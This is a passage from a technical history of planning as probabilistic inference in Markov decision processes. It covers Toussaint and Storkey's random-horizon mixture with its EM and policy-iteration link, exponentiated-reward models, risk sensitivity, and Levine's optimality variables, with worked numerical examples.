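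If a teacher turns left at each of two junctions with probability 0.8 when heading for the kitchen and 0.2 when heading for the office, two left turns are 0.64/0.04 = 16 times as probable if the goal is the kitchen. With equal priors, the kitchen's posterior probability is about 0.94. The marginal query is right here because the teacher actually has a goal and the observer wants to know which it is.

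The maze experiment had three possible goals. The observations were noisy, and the teacher made a detour and stopped before reaching a goal. The imitator identified the most probable goal and went there by its own route, without copying the detour. Verma and Rao compared this with an experiment by Meltzoff (1995), in which 18-month-old children watched an adult try and fail to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy. The children then pulled it apart themselves, which suggests that they had inferred what the adult was trying to do.

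The imitator can also act while the teacher is still moving. It weights its policy for each goal by that goal's current probability and takes the action with the highest total. In a second experiment, the teacher disappeared from view for part of the journey. The imitator kept moving towards likely goal locations and caught up when the teacher reappeared.

### Planning without a reward function

Verma and Rao wrote in 2005 that their approach "does not require a reward or utility function". The designer does not have to supply a table of rewards, and the network contains none. But in both papers they acknowledged that the problem is a special case of an MDP with a suitable reward function, and in 2006 they described one, with a high reward at the goal and zero or negative rewards elsewhere. The goal state serves the same purpose as such a reward, and the number of steps sets a deadline, since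 arriving even one step late does not count as success.

The network also favours shorter routes, because the "reached" node raises the prior of "stayput" once the robot is at the goal. Before that, all five actions have equal priors of 0.2. Suppose the designer sets the prior of "stayput" at the goal to 0.96. Each step of travel then multiplies the probability of a story by 0.2, and each step of waiting at the goal multiplies it by 0.96. To win, a route that takes one step longer has to be 0.96/0.2 = 4.8 times as probable on the remaining factors.

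This is a large penalty for an extra step. A three-step route that works 30% of the time scores 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.288, compared with 0.2 for a four-step route that never fails, so the MPE query picks the risky one. The penalty also depends on how many actions the robot has. Adding five actions that do nothing useful lowers the prior of each action to 0.1 and doubles the required ratio to 9.6. A designer who added a reward of −0.01 per step could at least see the number and judge whether it was sensible.

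The node also means that the MAP action sequence may not be the one most likely to succeed, because the action priors now depend on the state. In the corridor, suppose "stay" has a prior of 0.9 at the goal and both actions have priors of 0.5 elsewhere. Summing over the routes gives right-right-stay a weight of 0.144 and right-right-right a weight of 0.048, although the second plan is far more likely to succeed. Verma and Rao explicitly defined the best policy as one that reaches the goal by the shortest path, so they wanted a preference for speed, which their network expresses through action priors.

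They gained flexibility, because changing the destination means changing one piece of evidence, and the same network can plan a route, guess a teacher's destination and act while the destination is uncertain. But Toussaint and Storkey objected, as they did with Attias, that the designer still had to fix the total time and that the plan did not maximise expected return.

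## 2006: one binary reward at a random final time

Toussaint and Storkey wanted a network that could represent any reward function and needed no fixed deadline, but still had a single binary event to condition on. They therefore had to reconcile sums of rewards with products of probabilities.

### Sums and products

Suppose a task has two steps, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. One policy has expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.9 and 0.2. The second policy is better, with an expected return of 1.1 against 1.0. If the planner conditions on a reward of 1 at both steps, and the rewards are independent, the likelihood is 0.25 for the first policy and 0.18 for the second. Maximising the likelihood selects the worse policy because it maximises the probability of a reward at both steps rather than the expected total. Toussaint later noted that taking the logarithm does not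 help. It turns the product into a sum of log-probabilities without changing the ranking.

Now suppose a coin toss picks one of the two steps and only the payment at that step counts. The probability of a payment is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 under the first policy and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 under the second. Each probability is half the policy's expected return, so the policies are again ranked correctly. Zhang had computed the probability of each success event separately and added them outside the network. Picking one reward at random moves the addition into the network, which then needs only one success event.

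In their December report, Toussaint and colleagues mentioned exponentiating rewards as another way to reconcile sums of rewards with products of probabilities. They preferred a random final time because it handles discounting, does not require a fixed horizon and closely relates their method to a classical planning algorithm.

### The mixture of finite MDPs

Toussaint and Storkey replaced the endless MDP with a collection of finite ones, one for each possible final step T = 0, 1, 2 and so on. All of them share the start state, transition probabilities and policy of the original. The only reward is a binary variable r̂ at step T. Its probability comes from the original reward for the last state and action, which the December report rescales linearly, as Cooper had done with his value node:

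P(r̂ = 1 | s_T, a_T) = (R(s_T, a_T) − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The final step is itself a random variable, with the time prior

P(T) = (1 − γ)γᵀ.

With γ = 0.9, the episode ends at step 0 with probability 0.1, at step 1 with probability 0.09 and at step 2 with probability 0.081. The factor 1 − γ makes these probabilities add up to 1. The full model gives a complete episode the probability

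P(T) × P(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × P(r̂ | s_T, a_T),

where the first product runs over steps 0 to T and the second over steps 0 to T − 1.

Let V be the expected return of a policy in the original MDP, and suppose that the rewards already lie between 0 and 1, so that they need no rescaling. The likelihood of success is then

P(r̂ = 1) = Σ_T P(T) × P(r̂ = 1 | T)

= Σ_T (1 − γ)γᵀ × E[R_T]

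= (1 − γ)V.

The second line holds because an episode that ends at step T copies the original process up to that step. Its chance of success therefore equals E[R_T], the expected reward at step T in the original. Taking out the factor 1 − γ leaves the definition of the expected return. For rewards on any other scale, the same steps give

P(r̂ = 1) = [(1 − γ)V − R_min] / (R_max − R_min).

The likelihood is an increasing linear function of V, so the policy that maximises the likelihood also maximises the expected return. If γ = 1, the time prior is zero everywhere, so Toussaint and colleagues replaced it with equal probabilities for all steps below a very large number C.

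On the grid with the icy cell, conditioning on the exit favoured going up first. In the mixture with γ = 0.9, a robot that goes right and then keeps trying to go up has an expected return of 13.04 and a 0.209 probability of r̂ = 1. For a robot that goes up and then keeps trying to go right, the values are 8.80 and 0.171. The planner therefore now goes right first, to get the coin.

In 2021, *Forward and Backward Bellman equations improve the efficiency of EM algorithm* applied the same construction to teams of agents with limited views of the world. It calls the binary reward an "optimal variable", but the variable's probability is still a linearly rescaled reward. Toussaint and Storkey's formulation leaves the planning objective unchanged, as the equation above shows, although *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* cites it among earlier formulations that it describes as typically modifying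 the objective.

### Two passes that meet in the middle

The likelihood has the form that expectation maximisation needs, with the policy as the parameter, r̂ = 1 as the data, and the states, actions and T as hidden variables. Toussaint and Storkey found that two passes are enough for every possible T, so the E step doesn't need a separate inference for each one.

The forward pass computes αₜ(s), the probability that the robot is in state s at step t. The backward pass computes βₖ(s), the chance of success from state s with k steps left, as in Attias's model. Neither quantity depends on the length of the episode, so the program can start both passes before it has chosen a horizon. Whenever t steps of one and k steps of the other are available, the chance of success in an episode with T = t + k is

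L_T = Σₛ αₜ(s) × βₖ(s).

Take the three-cell corridor and a robot that always chooses "right". Suppose that the goal is absorbing and pays 1 at every step the robot spends there. The entries below are for the left cell, the middle cell and the goal, in that order:

| Steps computed | Forward pass, α | Backward pass, β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.8, 1 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.32, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.96, 1 |

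Combining the last row of β with the last row of α gives 0.04 × 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.96 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.973 for T = 4, and combining it with the middle row of α gives 0.896 for T = 3. The backward pass alone gave the same chances of success after four and three steps in Attias's model. Two rounds of both passes therefore cover every episode up to T = 4. The shortcut works because the model has evidence only at the start and end of each episode.

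The program can also check, as it runs, whether to stop. If L_T is still zero, no episode of length T leads from the start to a reward, so the passes must continue. The program can stop once new lengths, after discounting, add very little relative to the total so far.

By Bayes' rule, the same quantities give a posterior over the length of the episode:

P(T | r̂ = 1) = L_T × P(T) / P(r̂ = 1).

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the total probability of success is about 0.77. Lengths 0 and 1 have a combined prior probability of 0.19, but their posterior probability is zero because the robot needs at least two moves to succeed. The most probable length given success is T = 3, with probability about 0.085. Attias had to supply the number of steps, but here the program infers a distribution over it.

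### The exact and the greedy update

The backward pass also shows how good each action is. Let q̂(a, s) be the probability of success for a robot that takes action a in state s now and follows the current policy afterwards, averaged over the time left. With rewards between 0 and 1, it equals (1 − γ)Q(a, s), where Q is the expected return of taking the action and then following the policy. The exact M step sets

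π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) × q̂(a, s) / C(s),

where C(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This is the reward-weighted update that Dayan and Hinton analysed, with the long-run value of an action in place of its immediate reward. The forward probabilities cancel, because how often the robot visits a state makes no difference to which action is best there.

In their experiments, Toussaint and Storkey used a greedy version of the update, which gives all the probability in each state to the action with the highest q̂. Repeating the exact update without recomputing q̂ leads to the same policy, but the greedy version reaches it in one step.

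Verma and Rao's counterexample to the marginal query shows how the updates differ. In this example, a₁ is the better first action, even though one of the two actions that can follow it is fatal. After a₂, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and an initially random policy, q̂ is 0.41 for a₁ and 0.79 for a₂. The first update therefore favours a₂ as the first action, the same mistake as the marginal query. But this update also removes the fatal action after a₁, so the next E step raises q̂ for a₁ to 0.81.

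The greedy update then switches to a₁, and the policy is optimal after two rounds. The exact update multiplies the odds of a₁ by only 0.81/0.79, or about 1.025, each time, so it takes 29 updates for a₁ to become the more probable action. Toussaint explained that, in general, repetition is needed because the best action now depends on what the robot will do later. The inference therefore has to use a good future policy, which one pass cannot provide.

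### Policy iteration under another name

Policy iteration, a standard algorithm for MDPs, alternates between calculating the expected return of the current policy from every state and changing the policy to take the action with the highest Q in each state. An E step followed by a greedy M step does the same, since q̂ differs from Q only by a constant factor. Toussaint and colleagues stated as a lemma that, with exact inference, both methods produce the same sequence of policies on an ordinary MDP.

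EM is generally only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters increases the likelihood. Policy iteration is known to reach the best policy, so by the lemma the greedy form of EM does too. The exact update has the form that Štrupl and colleagues studied, so their convergence proof covers it under the same conditions. Furmston and Barber (2012) found in *A Unifying Perspective of Parametric Policy Search Methods for Markov Decision Processes* that EM's search direction is close to that of an approximate Newton method, which uses the curvature of the objective as well as its slope.

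Baioumy, Lacerda and colleagues (2021), in *On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference*, applied the mixture to tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Their binary variable stands for a maximal cost, so the greedy step picks the action that makes a maximal cost least probable. They used a flat prior over T and noted that the number of backward steps matters. Stopping after a fixed number of steps gives truncated policy iteration, which evaluates each policy only approximately before improving it.

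The equivalence also limits what the method contributes. Toussaint wrote in 2009 that, put critically, he and Storkey had introduced a "rather fancy, complicated new theory" and ended up with a classical algorithm. He thought the framework offered little benefit on simple MDPs and expected it to be more useful in problems with more variables or hidden states.

### Two mazes

The first experiment used a 100-by-100-cell maze. The robot could move in four directions or stay, and each action led to a random transition with probability 0.2. The walls were traps that ended the attempt. Toussaint and Storkey compared five rounds of greedy EM with policy iteration and with value iteration, which directly improves estimates of the best attainable return. They measured computation by the number of times each program looked up a transition probability.

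EM needed fewer lookups, but the authors warned against overstating this result. Their program was given the start state, so the forward pass could rule out cells the robot could not reach in time. The backward pass could rule out cells too far from the goal. They acknowledged that the other two algorithms could also use a similar forward pass. All three methods gave the same policy in the cells the robot was likely to visit. The experiment therefore shows that pruning helps when the start is known, but not that EM is better than dynamic programming.

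The December report adds a smaller maze, of 15 by 20 cells, with three routes from the start to the goal. The direct route is a narrow passage between two walls, where one bad move is fatal. The next goes through a narrow doorway, and the longest is safe. The probability of success rose with each round of EM:

| Rounds of EM | Probability of reward |
|---|---|
| 0 (random actions) | 0.000015 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
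| 2 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.61 |

A robot choosing actions at random would succeed about once in 67,000 attempts, so a learner that depended on recorded successes would have almost nothing to learn from. EM made most of its progress in two rounds because it uses the model to compute exact probabilities, even for very rare successes.

The posterior over T had several peaks, which reflect the typical lengths of the different routes. The area under each peak reflects that route's share of the total success probability. Even with random actions, routes longer than the direct one, which took about 15 steps, accounted for a significant share of the successes. Toussaint and colleagues suggested using this information to choose a new time prior that favours the longer routes. Such a prior could help the search, but it would no longer correspond to the original discount factor, so keeping it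 would change the objective.

The stopping rule might also miss a second peak. If few successful episodes have lengths between those of the short route and the safe one, the contribution from those lengths could be negligible, and the program could stop before it reaches the second peak. In the experiments, the horizon started at the length of the shortest possible episode and grew by 20% of that length with each round of EM, so it had doubled by the fifth round.

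### The golfer

Toussaint and Storkey then applied the same equations to continuous positions, where a program cannot list all the states. They approximated the forward and backward quantities with bell-shaped Gaussian curves. To move a curve forward or backward in time, their program moved a few representative points and fitted a new Gaussian to them, a technique called the unscented transform.

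The task was to move from near (0, 0) to a target at (1, 1). The probability of success was 1 at the target and fell much faster with horizontal error than with vertical error. A horizontal error of 0.01 or a vertical error of 0.32 lowered it to about 0.6. When the researchers limited the size of each step, the learned policy corrected horizontal errors more strongly than vertical ones and approached the target along a curve.

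In the "golfer" version, the policy could set the length of each step, but longer steps were noisier, as harder shots are in golf. After three rounds of EM, the policy began with a fairly hard shot and followed it with shorter, more accurate ones. This strategy comes from weighing distance against accuracy over several future steps, and nobody had programmed it. In a third task, the policy controlled the acceleration of a moving object and learned to speed it up and then brake.

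These examples show that researchers could reuse inference techniques developed for tracking and filtering. The paper plots the learned behaviour but does not compare it with another control method, so it is unclear how close the policies were to optimal. The link to policy iteration no longer applies, since it requires exact inference. Toussaint and Storkey said that approximate inference makes EM a qualitatively different algorithm.

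### Memory for a robot that sees only walls

Verma and Rao had handled unreliable sensors by replanning as new readings arrived. The method in the December report instead learns a controller in advance, whose internal memory takes one of a few values. The robot's next action depends on its current sensor reading and its memory, and each reading can also change the memory. EM jointly adjusts the action probabilities, how the memory changes and the initial memory. The likelihood is still linear in the expected return, because adding memory and sensor variables does not affect the proof.

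One test robot, the "turtle", could go forward, turn left or right, or wait. It failed to respond to one command in ten, and it could sense only whether there was a wall on each of its four sides. In a maze where it had to turn left, right, right and left at successive junctions, the learned controller needed three memory values to keep track of the corridors. Three values were also enough when the corridors had bends, because the turtle followed each corridor by reacting to the walls. The largest maze had 379 locations, or 1,516 states counting the turtle's orientation.

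Toussaint and colleagues also compared EM with gradient ascent on a finite state controller, in which each memory state directly determines an action. On a simple maze, EM needed two memory values and gradient ascent needed five. The computation for a round of EM grows with the square of the number of memory values, while the computation for a full gradient grows with the fourth power. EM was faster as the maze grew, but the two methods also used different types of controller, so the training method alone may not explain the difference. On the largest maze, an ordinary robot learned reliably over 100 runs for each of two goals, but the turtle's results come from single runs.

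The greedy update does not carry over to these problems, and the authors knew of no version that avoided quickly getting stuck in a local optimum. The exact update also needs the forward pass, because the visiting probabilities no longer cancel. Two places can look alike to the robot, so the best response to a reading depends on how often the robot is in each.

Later work used the same construction for more complex controllers. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) applied it to controllers with several levels of memory, where each round of EM increases the controller's value. *Anytime Planning for Decentralized POMDPs using Expectation Maximization* (2012) applied it to several agents. EM is not guaranteed to find the best joint policy, but in the paper's experiments its results were almost always close to those of a leading nonlinear optimisation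 method.

### A chance of dying at every step

Toussaint and colleagues connected the time prior to a traditional interpretation of discounting. If an agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying after each step, its lifespan has the distribution P(T). Each life ends with one binary reward, which they compared to "going to heaven or hell". The agent does not know how long it will live, so it must choose actions that do well on average over possible lifespans.

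In the usual survival interpretation of discounting, the agent collects every reward until it dies. It is alive at step t with probability γᵗ, the weight that discounting gives to that step, so its expected total reward equals the discounted return V. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) cites this standard result. In Toussaint and Storkey's model, only the last reward counts, and step t is the last with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the expected reward is (1 − γ)V. With γ = 0.9, an agent lives for ten steps on average, and the expected final reward is one tenth of the expected total. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses one reward at a random endpoint, but divides it by 1 − γ to restore the usual scale.

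Interpreting γ as the chance of survival assumes that this chance is the same whatever the agent does. A robot is more likely to break down on a staircase than in a corridor, and a constant γ cannot represent this. The designer has to include such dangers in the states, as the maze experiments did with walls that trap the robot. The 2026 model adds a separate survival probability that depends on the state and action.

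Discounting also gives a meaning to the choice that Attias's model left to the designer. In the corridor with the risky jump, a robot with a random lifespan reaches the goal in time with probability 0.7γ if it jumps and (0.8γ/(1 − 0.2γ))² if it goes right. Going right is better if γ is above about 0.78. The designer still has to choose γ, but γ determines how much value a reward loses by arriving one step later, and the same γ applies to every task.

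### When success means reaching the goal

Suppose the goal is absorbing and gives a reward of 1 at every step the robot spends there, while everything else gives 0. Then r̂ = 1 means that the robot has reached the goal by the time its life ends. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses a random time with the same distribution to interpret a discounted version of its problem. Maximising the discounted objective maximises the probability of reaching the target before both extinction and the random time.

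In the corridor, a robot that always goes right succeeds in this sense with probability 0.77 if γ = 0.9 and 0.975 if γ = 0.99. As the average lifespan grows, the figure approaches the probability of ever reaching the goal, which here is 1. A tester can check these probabilities by drawing a random lifespan for each run, stopping the robot at that step and recording whether it is at the goal. The event is observable if the record includes the lifespan.

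If the goal gives a reward only once, on arrival, r̂ = 1 instead means that the final time falls on the step when the robot is rewarded. This event is much less probable, but its probability ranks policies in the same way. In the December report's memory experiments, the robot returned to the start after every success. The report converts P(r̂ = 1) into an average interval between rewards because the probability is hard to interpret. With γ = 0.99, for example, P(r̂ = 1) is only about 0.015 for a robot that reaches the goal every 50 steps without fail.

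The small maze also seems to have given reward only on arrival. Under a flat time prior, the posterior over T is proportional to the chance of reward at each step. If the robot were rewarded for every step at an absorbing goal, this chance could never fall as T increased, so the posterior could not have several peaks. But with a single reward and C equally likely final steps, P(r̂ = 1) could not exceed 1/C. The reported values, which reach 0.61, make sense if they are sums over all arrival times without the factor 1/C. They would then be the robot's chances of reaching the goal, which is how the paper describes them.

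With graded rewards, a further random draw decides whether r̂ = 1, as one did for V = T in Cooper's network. When the grid robot enters the icy cell on its last step, r̂ = 1 has probability 0.55, and even a last step with zero reward gives it probability 0.09. For the robot that goes for the coin first, about 36% of all successes occur on steps with zero reward, mostly after it has left through the exit. We cannot tell from a record of cells and rewards whether r̂ was 1. Planning can also do without this event, as *Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems* (2012) does by weighting each path by its reward and normalising the weights.

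### Lost correlations and shifted rewards

The mixture preserves the average reward at each step but not how rewards at different steps are correlated. Suppose one machine tosses a coin once to decide whether to give a reward of 1 at both of two steps or at neither. Another tosses a new coin at each step to decide whether to give a reward of 1 at that step. Both give 0.5 per step on average, so r̂ = 1 is equally probable for both, whatever the time prior. But the first machine gives no reward half the time, and the second only a quarter of the time, so the second is better for someone who needs at least one reward.

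Toussaint and colleagues acknowledged that the model leaves out such correlations but said that they do not affect the expected return. This is correct, because the average of a sum depends only on the averages of its terms. However, a planner cannot use the mixture to look for a plan with a high probability of earning some minimum total, because each episode in the model contains at most one reward.

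Linear rescaling adds a constant to every reward before dividing, and this is harmless only if it raises every policy's expected return by the same amount. In an endless MDP it does, because adding c to each reward raises every expected return by c/(1 − γ). In a task that ends, a policy that takes longer collects the constant more often. Suppose one option gives a reward of 6 and ends the task, while another gives 2 at each of two steps, with no discounting. The first is better, with a total of 6 rather than 4. If the designer adds 4 to every reward to remove negative values elsewhere in the task, the totals become 10 and 12, and the second option looks better.

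Milosevic, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference*, give a formula from which we can derive when adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In their model, an imagined episode ends after each step with a probability that can depend on the state and action, and a new one then begins. A policy's score is its average reward per step divided by its average probability of ending. Adding c to every reward therefore adds c times the average episode length to the score. If that length is the same under every policy, the ranking cannot change. A constant ending probability of 1 − γ, as in Toussaint and Storkey's time prior, guarantees this.

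The theorem therefore still holds for a task that ends if the designer lets the process continue in a final state with reward 0 and rescales that 0 with the other rewards. In the example, over ten steps, both options then gain 40, and the first stays ahead by 46 to 44. The cost-based version by Baioumy and colleagues has such a state, because its goal is absorbing and has zero cost. If moves cost between 1 and 3, the minimum cost is the goal's 0, so rescaling only divides the costs. If a programmer took the minimum over the moves alone, every move that costs 1 would be rescaled to 0, and a detour of fifty such moves would have a lower total cost than a single move that originally cost 2.

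## Exponentiated rewards and the optimality variable, 2005–2018

Verma and Rao's goal-only planner did not account for anything good or bad that happened on the way to the goal. In the same 2006 paper, they added rewards to the network, using an idea they credited to their December 2005 technical report.

### Reward nodes beside a goal state

The new network has a binary node Rₜ at every time step, with arrows from that step's state and action. With the largest reward shifted to 0, the node's probability is the exponentiated reward

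P(Rₜ = 1 | s, a) = exp(γᵗR(s, a)/λ).

The program still enters the goal state as evidence, and also enters Rₜ = 1 at every step. Success now means that the robot ends at the goal and every reward node equals 1.

Call a sequence of states and actions that ends at the goal a story. The exponents of its reward nodes add up, so taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

λ log P(story, all Rₜ = 1) = λ log P(story) + Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ).

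If every action has only one possible result and the action priors are equal, the first term on the right is the same for every feasible story. The most probable explanation (MPE) is then the plan with the largest total reward. When outcomes are random, the program maximises a weighted sum of the story's log-probability and its reward. Verma and Rao acknowledged that this is "different from the expected reward", which requires averaging over states and, in their view, is much harder to compute.

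The temperature λ determines how heavily reward weighs against probability. The grid with the icy cell gives an example with two steps, no discounting and reward nodes that depend on the result of each move. The plan (up, right) reaches the exit with probability 0.81 and collects 10. The plan (right, up) goes over the ice and picks up the coin, so it collects 15 but reaches the exit with probability 0.45. The coin multiplies the second plan's score by exp(5/λ), so the program chooses that plan if exp(5/λ) is greater than 0.81/0.45 = 1.8, which is true for any λ below about 8.5.

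Crossing the ice also has the higher expected return, at 9.0 against 8.55. But with λ = 1 the coin multiplies the score by 148, and the program would still choose the ice even if only one crossing in 160 succeeded and the expected return fell to about 4.6. The query leaves out failed crossings because it conditions on the robot having reached the exit.

Verma and Rao tested the reward nodes on the two simulated office floors. The table gives the average reward for each method:

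| | Q-MDP | PBVI | HSVI | MPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Hallway2 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The floors are an easy test of reward nodes. Hallway2 gives a reward only at the goal, so a planner never has to choose between a small reliable reward and a large uncertain one.

### A sure reward or a gamble

Suppose there is no goal state, and an agent can choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The certain reward has the higher expected value, 0.6 against 0.5. Linear rescaling leaves these numbers unchanged, so the success probabilities are also 0.6 and 0.5, and a planner that maximises the probability of success takes the certain reward.

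To exponentiate the rewards, the designer first subtracts 1 from each. The sure reward becomes −0.4, and the gamble's possible rewards become 0 and −1. At λ = 1, the sure reward has a success probability of exp(−0.4) = 0.670. The gamble's success probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−1) = 0.684, so the planner gambles. The table gives the results for three temperatures. Its last column shows the guaranteed reward that would have the same success probability as the gamble.

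| λ | Sure 0.6 | Gamble, outcomes summed out | Gamble, MPE score | Equivalent certain payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.503 | 0.5 | 0.863 |
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.684 | 0.5 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.525 |

A planner that sums out the outcomes therefore gambles at λ = 0.2 and λ = 1, and takes the sure reward at λ = 5. The choice switches at a λ of about 1.22. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a chance of a very good outcome raises the average more than an equal chance of a bad outcome lowers it. When λ is large compared with the rewards, the equivalent payment is roughly the mean plus the variance divided by 2λ. For the gamble at λ = 5, this gives 0.5 + 0.25/10 = 0.525.

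As λ grows, exponentiation approaches a linear rescaling of the rewards, so Cooper's argument for a linear map applies again. But the success probabilities also all approach 1, so the posterior hardly distinguishes between the actions.

The MPE query instead scores the gamble by its most probable successful outcome, a win, so the gamble scores 0.5 at every temperature. The sure reward of 0.6 scores higher than the gamble at λ = 1 but lower at λ = 0.2. At λ = 5, even a certain reward of 0 scores higher than an even chance of winning 1, because its score is exp(−0.2) = 0.82. The higher score for the sure 0.6 at λ = 1 is therefore not evidence that MPE ranks options by expected reward.

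### Robot arms and imagined sensor readings

Toussaint and colleagues had passed over exponentiated rewards in December 2006, but by 2009 Toussaint was using them himself. In robotics, engineers usually write the objective as a cost to minimise, and Toussaint (2009), in *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference*, added a binary variable zₜ at each step with

P(zₜ = 1 | state, control) = exp(−cost).

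He contrasted this with the tradition of Cooper and of Dayan and Hinton, whose binary variable has a probability proportional to reward or utility. For one fixed trajectory, the log-probability that all the zₜ equal 1 is exactly minus its total cost, so the most likely trajectory is also the cheapest. For random trajectories, Jensen's inequality gives only

log P(all zₜ = 1) ≥ −(expected cost).

Toussaint noted that maximising the left side does not necessarily minimise the expected cost. He wanted to find a good trajectory quickly rather than an exact solution to the stochastic problem.

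The exponential suits robotics because penalties are often squared distances, and the exponential of a negative squared distance is a bell curve. If a robot's penalty is d²/8, where d is the distance in centimetres from its hand to a cup, the probability exp(−d²/8) has the same shape as the likelihood of a sensor reading with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Conditioning on success is then like receiving a slightly inaccurate reading that places the hand at the cup. Toussaint and Goerick's *A Bayesian view on motor control and planning* derives standard control laws from such readings. A perfectly accurate reading gives the usual formula for moving a hand exactly to its target. A less accurate reading adds a tolerance that engineers already used to keep robots stable in awkward postures.

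If the dynamics are also linear and the noise is Gaussian, the Riccati equations from control theory give an exact solution, working backwards from the final step. Toussaint's inference equations are the same except that they combine the noise with the cost of control, whereas the best control in the classical solution does not depend on the amount of noise.

A one-step example shows why. A robot has to move exactly 1 metre, and its movement is the sum of its control and random noise. If the control's prior and the noise both have a mean of 0 and the same variance, conditioning on arrival gives the control a posterior mean of 0.5 metres, with noise supplying the other half metre. This reasonably explains how a robot that arrived probably got there, but a robot that applies a control of 0.5 metres will on average stop half a metre short.

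Toussaint tested the method on a simulated humanoid with 39 joint angles. In one task, it had to reach under an obstacle in front of its head while keeping its balance. In the other, it had to move its hand from below a table, around the edge, to a target. He compared the method with iLQG, a standard algorithm that repeatedly applies the Riccati equations to an approximation of the problem. Across the two tasks and two cost settings, one version of his method averaged between 2.2 and 3.2 seconds, while iLQG averaged between 4.2 and 6.0. They reached nearly the same costs. The experiment measured how fast each program found a good trajectory and did not test how well the robot coped with noise.

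### Control costs without a binary event

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, used exponentiated costs but no binary variable. They start from the system's free dynamics, which describe what it does without control. The controller can choose different transition probabilities, but pays for the change. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 only if they are equal. Written with an explicit λ, the problem is to minimise

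λ × KL(controlled dynamics, free dynamics) + expected state cost.

The solution multiplies the free probability of each trajectory by exp(−cost/λ) and normalises the results. A program for Bayesian networks can compute this the same way it computes a posterior.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example could change its chance of winning, subject to this control penalty. With λ = 1, the best controller would raise that chance from 0.5 to 0.731. Its expected reward would be 0.731 and the penalty would be 0.111, leaving 0.620, which is the gamble's equivalent payment in the table. Exact conditioning therefore values the gamble as if the agent could improve its odds by accepting the penalty. That value is correct if the agent can actually do this, but most gamblers can't.

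Kappen and colleagues' temperature, λ, sets how heavily effort is penalised. They showed its effect with a version of the stag hunt, a game in which a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch a more valuable stag. Two hunters moved on a five-by-five grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the centre. With λ = 10 each hunter went for a hare, and with λ = 0.1 they caught the stag together. In larger games the total cost changed abruptly near λ = 1.

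The weights in this game cannot be the probabilities of a binary variable, because some exceed 1. A stag has a cost of −10, so at λ = 0.1 its weight is exp(100). Subtracting a large enough constant from the exponents would bring the weights below 1 without changing the solution, but the calculation works without this step.

### Artificial observations

In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) worked out how these methods relate to ordinary expected cost. They noted that Kappen and colleagues' solution may require transition probabilities that no available control can produce. In their model, they kept the binary variable, set its probability of being 1 to exp(−cost/λ), and called the values fixed at 1 "artificial observations".

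They considered what happens if a program repeatedly replaces the policy with the posterior, as Dayan and Hinton did. They proved that the policy converges to one that maximises

λ log E[exp(−total cost/λ)],

where E is the average over chance. Control theorists know this as a risk-sensitive objective. As λ grows, it approaches the ordinary expected cost with its sign reversed. They showed that Toussaint's 2009 method amounts to one round of this procedure, and that using its most likely policy gives risk-seeking control.

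In the gamble example, an agent that starts with equal probabilities and repeats this update at λ = 1 converges to the gamble, whose probability passes 0.9 after 110 rounds. At λ = 5 the agent converges to the sure reward, whose probability passes 0.9 after 147 rounds. At λ = 50, which is even closer to risk-neutral, this takes about 1,130 rounds. Raising the temperature removes the preference for risk but makes learning very slow.

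Rawlik and colleagues also gave an update without this tradeoff. It looks for the policy whose trajectories under the real dynamics are distributed most closely to the posterior. In a one-step problem, this means averaging each action's rewards before exponentiating. Each round then multiplies the odds of choosing the sure reward by exp(0.1/λ), so the agent converges to it at any temperature. Its probability passes 0.9 after 22 rounds at λ = 1 and after 5 at λ = 0.2. They proved that the expected cost converges to the lowest possible value if the problem has finitely many steps and the starting policy gives every action some probability.

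### Levine's optimality variables

The model became widely known through Levine's (2018) tutorial on what researchers now call control as inference, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine added a binary "optimality variable" Oₜ to each step. Oₜ = 1 means that the step is optimal, and this has probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. He made λ optional, since dividing all the rewards by λ has the same effect. He admitted that the exponential might look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice", but justified it by the simple posterior it produces. When each action has only one possible result, the most probable trajectory in this posterior is the one with the highest total reward, and other trajectories become exponentially less probable as their total reward falls.

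Later papers adopted the name and the formula. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) subtracts the largest reward from each reward and divides by a temperature, as Verma and Rao did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents control as inference with an optimality variable at each step, and warns that exact inference gives risk-seeking policies when outcomes are random.

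Levine traced the preference for risk to the backward pass. Let V(s′) be the value of the next state, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a in state s. With an explicit λ, exact conditioning gives

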